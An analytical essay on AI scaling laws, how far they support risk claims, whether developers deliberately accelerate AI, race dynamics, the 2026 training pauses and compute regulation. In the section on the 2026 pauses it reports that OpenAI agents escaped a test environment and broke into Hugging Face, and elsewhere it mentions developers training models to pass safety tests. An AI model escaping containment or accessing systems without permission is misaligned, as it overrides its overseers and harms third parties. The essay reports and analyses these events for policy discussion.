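Small models were harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four combinations therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger. The small model will often look worse than it is, and an improvement partly due to luck will be attributed to compute. Porian and colleagues saw a similar bias when they corrected the 2020 set-up. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser lowered the loss considerably at small budgets but only marginally at large ones. Careless experiments can exaggerate the return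 on compute, but the loss still falls with compute when the experiments are done carefully.

Replications by outsiders are stronger evidence than agreement among developers. Porian and colleagues, who worked mostly at universities, trained their own models and published their data and code. Besiroglu and colleagues found a mistake in DeepMind's formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, by researchers at Stanford and the Swiss university EPFL, showed that DeepMind's parameter counts could be read in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2 percent. All three readings led to a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. These teams could have built their reputations by overturning a famous result. They corrected parts of it, but none found that more compute failed to lower the loss.

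Two of the three studies reanalysed DeepMind's original runs, so they checked its calculations without adding new evidence about models. The largest model Porian and colleagues trained had 901 million parameters. The Delphi suite has since reached about 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute Anthropic described to investors in 2023. Outsiders still depend mainly on what developers choose to report about the largest runs.

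### From loss to ability

The experiments support the claim that more compute lowers loss. The argument for risk also requires that more compute makes models more capable, and the evidence for that is more mixed.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 2022 that predicting the words in a sentence "is not tantamount to" deep comprehension. In February 2025 he wrote that pure scaling had failed and that a major correction might come soon. Companies instead spent much more, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index kept rising, so his expectation of only mild improvements now looks wrong. His distinction between loss and comprehension still holds, especially since much of the later progress came from training models to reason and not from pre-training alone.

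In late 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that reasonable people could disagree even about whether progress had already slowed, because "capability" depends so much on how one measures it.

Studies of individual tests appear to contradict each other. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. On a test of common-sense questions, scores went up and down for one group's models but followed a clean curve for another's. The two groups used different model designs and numbers of answer choices.

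Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success. The team, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here *Q* is the accuracy, *C* is the compute, and *A* and *α* are constants for each test. If a given proportional increase in compute halves the left-hand side, accuracy might rise from 50 to 71 percent, and two more such increases would raise it to 84 and then 92 percent. The team fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve tests was about two percentage points, although it was 5.6 on a set of school mathematics problems.

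Both results can be right. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training data and the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, and fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Under those conditions, a developer can forecast scores on a known test reasonably well a modest distance beyond the fitted runs. The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on a similar 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when their sizes and designs differ.

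But developers change their data from one generation to the next, which makes losses hard to compare. Lourie and colleagues found that the training collection that looked better for a given task could look worse when they measured loss on a different text. Today's models also barely have the abilities that worry people most. They score near chance on tests of those abilities, and Krajewski and colleagues had to discard results in that range. Someone can therefore be confident that more compute will make models better at many things and still have little idea when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

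None of these difficulties comes from the feedback between belief and investment. They would remain if every developer trained models out of pure curiosity.

### Will developers keep using more compute?

The feedback applies fully to this claim. When people make a forecast come true by believing it, its record comes entirely from years in which they believed it, so the forecast can have an excellent record and still fail without warning.

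Suppose compute grows fivefold in any year in which investors stay confident, and confidence collapses for good with some fixed probability each year. An analyst who predicts fivefold growth has been right six years in a row. A run that long has a probability of 89 percent if the yearly chance of collapse is 2 percent, and 53 percent if it is 10 percent, so the analyst's record favours the lower chance by less than two to one. But the probability that growth lasts another ten years is 82 percent in the first case and 35 percent in the second.

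The trend is less fragile over the next year or two, because companies have already committed much of the money. Doubts that begin today would mainly lead to cuts in projects due to open several years from now. So an argument that depends on two more years of growth is much stronger than one that depends on ten.

A warning based on the trend can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If someone predicts that growing compute will make AI dangerous, and governments or companies respond by limiting compute, the growth stops. The forecast has then failed, but its failure doesn't show that AI would have been safe at the level of compute it described.

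### How much should a forecast count?

Many public forecasts of growth come from people who are raising money for it. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor recommend giving such forecasts less weight than journalists usually do. They accept that insiders see unreleased models early, but they think this gives insiders a lead of a few months at most, because several companies are close to the frontier and some publish a lot. They weigh this small advantage against the insiders' large commercial interest. Their example is Sutskever, who promoted scaling while OpenAI needed capital and began to stress its limits once he was running a start-up with much less money than its rivals.

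The example suggests bias but doesn't prove it. By late 2024 developers were reporting trouble with their next models, so Sutskever also had ordinary reasons to change his mind. He had also argued for scale in private emails in 2017, though Musk, whose money OpenAI wanted, was among the recipients.

An executive who is raising money is likely to predict continued growth whether or not it is coming, so a listener should discount the prediction. Suppose the listener thinks growth has a 50 percent chance, and the executive would predict it 95 percent of the time if it were coming and 85 percent of the time if it were not. The prediction should then raise the listener's estimate only to 53 percent. The same prediction from a disinterested analyst who is right 70 percent of the time should raise it to 70 percent.

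One could object that an executive, unlike a weather forecaster, can help cause what they predict. An executive who predicts growth and then raises $10 billion will spend it on chips, which produces some of that growth. On this view, a listener should give little weight to the prediction as evidence of what the executive knows, and more weight to the money once it arrives. A signed order for chips is better evidence than a speech because breaking the order costs money.

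Adding more forecasters helps less than one might expect, because so many of them look at the same graph. Suppose a published curve points to the right answer 75 percent of the time, and each analyst reads it correctly 90 percent of the time. Any one analyst is then right 70 percent of the time:

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

The second term covers the analysts who misread a misleading curve and are right by accident. Now compare a group of analysts who all use this curve with a group who are equally reliable but each have separate evidence. In both cases the listener starts at 50 percent, and every analyst predicts growth:

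| Number of analysts | Probability of growth, separate evidence | Probability of growth, same curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 74% |
| 3 | 93% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 75% |

A listener can be almost certain of growth if ten analysts predict it from separate evidence. But when all ten rely on the same curve, their forecasts can't raise the listener's confidence above 75 percent, the reliability of the curve itself, no matter how many more analysts use it. Their agreement confirms that they have read the curve correctly. Together, the ten forecasts provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

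AI forecasters are not quite this dependent on each other, since some also know about power supplies, chip orders or sales. But that evidence can depend on the compute trend too, because an investor persuaded by the trend may have funded a developer's chip order. Anyone counting forecasts should first ask what each forecaster would still believe if the graph of that trend had never existed.

### Are more capable models more dangerous?

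A scaling law's formula relates a model's loss to its parameters and training tokens. It includes nothing about what people do with the finished model, so even a perfect law, with no feedback or commercial interest behind it, could not establish whether the model is risky.

Two models at the same point on the curve can pose very different risks. After pre-training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that such methods can change a model's performance substantially without changing its pre-training compute. One developer might produce a model that refuses to help attack a hospital's computers, while another uses the same compute to produce one that helps. The risks also depend on whether only a few vetted researchers can use the model or anybody can download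 it. Defenders may also gain from a more capable model, for instance by finding security flaws before attackers do.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor call the link between capability and real-world usefulness "extremely weak". Companies take years to build products around a new ability, and customers take longer to adopt them. Unreliability is one obstacle, and Narayanan and his coauthors point out that nobody would want a food delivery app that works only 80 percent of the time. Their reasoning applies well to dangers that require wide adoption, such as AI taking over important decisions throughout an economy. It applies less well to misuse. A criminal who can easily try again may be content with a tool that works 20 percent of the time, because ten independent attempts would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success.

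To support the claim about danger, researchers need other kinds of evidence. They can test directly whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, or whether it tries to get around restrictions while doing an ordinary task. They can also measure how much it helps people. In a controlled trial, one group of beginners might attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model, and another group with only a search engine. If 15 of 100 succeed with the model and 5 of 100 without it, the model has tripled the success rate. A good score on a written biology test wouldn't show that, because a model may answer the questions correctly and still be a poor guide in a laboratory.

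Records of incidents are also useful, especially for harms that testers didn't think of. But these records arrive late, and companies may not disclose them all.

It helps to have outside bodies, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, test for dangerous abilities, because they don't need to convince investors that the next model will be better. They still rely on developers for access, and a developer that knows the tests can train its model to do well on them, as Diaz and Madaio's account of metrics would predict. Positive results are also more conclusive than negative ones. Getting a model to complete an attack shows that it can, but if testers fail, somebody with more time or skill may still succeed.

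### Emissions scenarios

Developers' choice to buy compute isn't enough to disqualify the AI curves as evidence. Human choices also cause the rise in carbon dioxide, and nobody dismisses that record for this reason. But developers aim to increase compute, whereas carbon dioxide is a by-product that a power company would be no worse off without. AI developers also gain when people believe that compute will keep growing, so their statements and their choice of graphs need more checking.

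Emissions scenarios in climate science are a closer counterpart to scaling laws. A scenario describes what would follow if people emitted a given amount, without predicting that they will. As a simple example, suppose people emit enough carbon dioxide each year to raise its concentration by 5 parts per million if all of it stayed in the air. If 57 percent stays, the concentration rises by 2.85 parts per million a year, from 432 in 2026 to about 500 in 2050. If people halved their emissions immediately and the same share stayed, it would reach about 466 in 2050.

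A scaling law permits the same kind of statement. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, five years of growth would give:

| If compute grows each year by | Compute after five years | Share of the loss above the floor that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3,125× | 24% |
| 2× | 32× | 54% |
| nothing | 1× | 100% |

Investors' beliefs can influence which row comes true, but they don't change the numbers within a row. An optimist and a sceptic can therefore use the same table while disagreeing about which row to expect. The feedback is a problem when someone presents the top row as a forecast only because compute has grown that quickly so far.

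The climate scenarios do have an advantage over the AI table, which stops at loss. Scientists can estimate how much warming a given concentration of carbon dioxide causes because they know how the gas absorbs infrared light, though they still argue about the exact amount. Outside institutes could begin to extend the AI table by giving the same test of a dangerous ability to models trained with different amounts of compute. But to fit a useful curve, they would need models that already score clearly above chance, so the ability would already have started to appear.

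## Does following the recipe show deliberate acceleration?

Whichever row of that table comes true, developers will have bought the compute behind it. But a company can choose to buy chips without choosing everything that follows from the purchase. To show that it deliberately accelerates AI, a critic has to establish three things:

- The company knew roughly what more compute would do.
- It wanted faster progress, or accepted it as the price of something else.
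- It could have done otherwise.

A company may have accelerated AI deliberately and still have had a good reason. Similarly, a driver who does 150 kilometres an hour to get someone to hospital is speeding deliberately, even if she dreads a crash. Her reason may excuse the speeding, but it doesn't make it accidental, as a jammed accelerator would.

### What developers knew

The clearest record of what developers knew is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a post about why the company exists. Some of Anthropic's founders worked out the scaling laws at OpenAI in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3. They recall that the laws helped justify the cost of training it. They also wanted a model that could read and write, because it would be easier to train one to engage with human values.

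Anthropic used the same scaling laws to explain why it was worried. It expected the compute used in the largest training runs to grow about a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year, slightly below the growth Epoch AI has measured since 2020. GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and many staff felt that a much larger jump could bring AI to human level on most tasks. They put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Yet nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably well, and competition could push companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy ones, with results that Anthropic wrote "could be catastrophic".

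Jared Kaplan, the 2020 paper's first author, gave almost the same account of scaling laws in his written statement to the US Senate, under the heading "AI Safety Risks".

The founders' knowledge had a gap, because scaling laws predict loss and not abilities. Anthropic admitted that its forecast of human-level performance relied on intuition. OpenAI still faced the same problem in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published some of the company's internal loss figures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with each level:

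| Loss on OpenAI's test set | What appeared, or is expected |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | More advances, of an unknown kind |

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing of the last row, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." He added that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

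A developer in this position knows that it is paying for a more capable model, even if it can't foresee everything the model will be able to do. That meets the first condition, which only requires the developer to foresee faster progress. Accepting a danger also requires believing that there is one, and Anthropic has said publicly since 2023 that there is. A developer that used the same formula but never expected serious harm knew that its models would improve, but it did not knowingly accept a danger.

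### The comparison with Exxon

Critics of AI companies can compare them to Exxon. In 2015, journalists found internal memos showing that the oil company had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet, with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050".

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes later checked the company's forecasts against what happened and judged 63 to 83 percent of them accurate. On average, the company's scientists had expected 0.20 °C of warming per decade. Their projections were at least as good as those of academic and government models, according to a conference abstract by Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023). In public, however, the company exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models, as Supran explained in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in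 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023).

AI developers have also accurately forecast how their own products would perform, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's loss. But OpenAI was predicting an improvement it was trying to achieve, whereas Exxon's scientists were predicting a harm. Developers' forecasts of catastrophe mostly concern events that have not happened, so nobody can check their accuracy the way Supran and colleagues checked Exxon's forecasts.

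Another difference is that Exxon publicly cast doubt on the science behind its own projections, while AI developers published their recipe, used it to raise money and explained it to politicians. Critics therefore can't accuse the developers of hiding it and don't need leaked memos to show what they knew. But while Exxon's climate projections gave no other oil company a reason to drill, publishing the recipe probably helped speed up the AI field, because other developers used the 2020 recipe to build models even larger than GPT-3.

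### Wanting capability and accepting risk

Following the recipe shows that a developer wants a better model, but not that it wants one quickly. A company could use the 2022 recipe to plan one large training run every ten years. Evidence that developers wanted speed has to come from other sources, such as the 2017 emails in which Sutskever asked for exponential growth in hardware, or Anthropic's warning to investors that rivals would soon be unable to catch up with the leaders.

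Many companies want to be faster than their rivals, which is slightly different from wanting the whole field to be fast. A company that only wants to be first would be content if everyone else slowed down. But when several companies want to be first, the field speeds up even if none of them wants it to.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries. It generally didn't publish its research on making models more capable, because it did not wish to speed up progress. If this is sincere, Anthropic accepts acceleration as a cost of its safety work. It gave four reasons why that work needs the largest models:

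- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only with large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods and problems change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a leading company can influence its rivals through a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts a responsible practice and they feel pressure to copy it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and claims only that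 Anthropic's overall effect is good.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees about the overall effect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that when Anthropic races to set an example, other companies copy the racing as well as the example. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low, so he doesn't think the example is worth the added racing. He also points out that Amodei admits a company in second place can still set an example. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

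One argument for working on the largest models is that the worst problems may appear only in them. If so, a developer may have to build a dangerous model to find out that it is dangerous. This is easier to justify if the developer can contain the model while studying it than if it must also sell the model to pay for the next one.

Both sides are weighing lost preparation time against a careful company's influence. Suppose each year of preparation lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points, and the company's presence brings dangerous AI forward by two years. Its research and example must then lower the chance by more than four points to outweigh the lost time. Nobody has measured either effect, so these numbers are only an illustration.

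In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By his own reasoning, a company that had brought those levels forward by a year or two would have to do a lot of good to make up for the added risk. He could reply that extra time was less useful in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying such models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. On that view, reaching today's models sooner did little harm, provided developers then slowed down. But the early race also attracted rivals, investors and chip orders, which now make it harder to slow down.

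Whether or not the defence succeeds, Anthropic meets the second condition. It wanted more capable models, knew that working on them might speed up the field, and accepted that risk for reasons it has explained.

### Would one company's restraint matter?

A developer can obviously decline to buy more chips. The race objection is that this would achieve little, because its rivals would carry on.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the AI boom anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

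How much one company's restraint achieves depends on how many others are close behind. Suppose each company, working alone, would take an average of two years to reach some level of ability, and that its chance of getting there is the same every month. With *n* equally good companies, the first arrives after an average of 24/*n* months:

| Companies at the front | Average time until the first arrives | Extra delay if one stops |
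|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 8 days |

The remaining companies would probably hire some of the staff and rent some of the chips, so the delay would be shorter. Still, the race objection is much weaker with two leaders than with ten. In the autumn of 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated progress. If so, either of them could influence the pace more than the objection suggests.

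Slowing down can also be in a company's interest if it expects its main rival to do the same. Here are some invented values for one company's four possible outcomes:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 2.5 | 2 |

Racing alone brings more sales but also a greater risk of disaster, so in this example the company does best by matching its rival. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 1 + 2*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + 0.5*p*. The company is free to slow down, but it has good reason to do so only if it trusts its rival enough to put *p* above two-thirds.

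If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2.5, the company would race whatever its rival did, and promises between companies would be useless. Only a law or some other penalty would then change the company's decision. People who disagree about voluntary slowdowns may therefore disagree about how much a company gains by racing alone.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had promised not to develop more powerful models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed that policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is consistent with a sincere belief in the race objection, but it also means that the promise protects least when competition is closest, which is when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

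In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

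The title of Amodei's September essay echoed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July. He had two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that a more capable swarm like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
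3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step could make the others easier. In the example above, a company needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival would slow down, and evaluators inside the rival could help provide that confidence. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that first step. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects the public from some misuse, but the company can still use it to build the next one.

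Others rejected a slowdown. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Alberto reports that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Later in September, OpenAI dropped plans to release the successor to GPT-6 Astra after the new model did worse on safety tests.

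Six METR researchers began working inside Anthropic in mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangements at both companies but complained that evaluators had not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended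 a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "A six-week delay is very substantial." At the industry's recent pace, compute grows by about 20 percent in six weeks and the Capabilities Index rises by 1.6 points. A rival could gain a noticeable advantage in that time, but six weeks is short for a field that may need years to solve its safety problems.

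The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a new model doubled the speed of research, two weeks without it would set the company back about one week, and 60 to 90 days would set it back about four to six weeks. The actual delay is probably shorter because the company can keep using its older models in the meantime.

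These measures are good evidence that a leading developer can do otherwise, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks when it announced them, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. But one morning's trading doesn't show what shareholders would tolerate for a year. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

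Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks why he believes this, and whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Democratic majority in the new Congress may make some AI law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

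### Regulating compute

Governments can regulate compute more easily than most other inputs to AI. A published idea is hard to take back, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, a large building and a lot of electricity. Nvidia designs most of the chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. The United States already uses this concentration to restrict China's access to chips, a policy Amodei supports.

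Outsiders can also estimate how much compute a run used. If each of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range is wide, but even the low end is above the main legal thresholds:

| Law | Training compute | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce it |
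| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident-reporting duties, with more for the largest companies |

By the 2022 recipe, the European threshold corresponds to a model with about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. Neither law forbids developers from crossing its threshold. The thresholds identify models that need more scrutiny and don't limit how fast developers increase their compute.

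They also become less accurate as training methods improve. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, as Forethought's source estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will be much cheaper to match later:

| Years from now | Compute needed to match the model | Largest run, growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
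| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |

After a little over two years, a developer could match the model without reaching even the European threshold. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold threefold every year to keep catching models of the same ability, but raise it fivefold every year to catch only the largest few, so a single threshold can't do both. A threshold for training compute also doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer questions.

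Efficiency gains would also weaken a strict cap on compute. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, increasing compute fivefold and efficiency threefold each year cuts the loss above the floor by about 38 percent a year. If governments froze training compute and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, this loss would still fall by about 18 percent a year. A freeze would probably slow efficiency gains, since engineers need compute to test new methods, but progress would continue for some time.

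Diario TI reports that Amodei would rather block models that pass thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he gives no values for them. They would measure danger more directly than a count of operations does. However, a regulator can check planned compute before training starts, and can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

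Pachocki's proposal falls between the two. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss and not to cross them until they can monitor models better. A developer could then use a scaling law to decide when to stop as well as what to buy. Loss also reflects improvements in methods. A METR employee calls loss a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency (Mowshowitz, 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

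Comparing loss between companies is difficult, however. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits words into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. But companies also train on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the loss measured after pre-training. Exame notes that Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

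### One company and the whole industry

A developer that follows the recipe shows that it wanted a more capable model and had good reason to expect one. If it also believed that such models could be catastrophic, it knowingly accepted a risk. Anthropic has met this description since at least 2023. A company that followed the same recipe without believing in the danger may have been careless, but its training runs alone can't prove that it knew of the risk. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the much faster fall in its loss during 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, with automation playing a smaller part, so OpenAI largely paid for this acceleration.

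The industry as a whole is different because nobody runs it. Several companies could each prefer slower progress and still increase their compute fivefold a year because they expect the others to. Nobody would have chosen the overall pace, even though each purchase was deliberate. AI companies have no joint roadmap through which they could agree to slow down, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

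This defence weakened during 2026. The leaders of several large developers said publicly that they favoured slowing down, and two companies showed that they could delay training. If these developers refuse a workable agreement, they will have chosen the industry's pace as well as their own. Governments share that responsibility, because they can remove the legal obstacles and bind companies that won't join. Trump could support such rules for every leading American developer, so his refusal is also a decision about how fast the industry goes.
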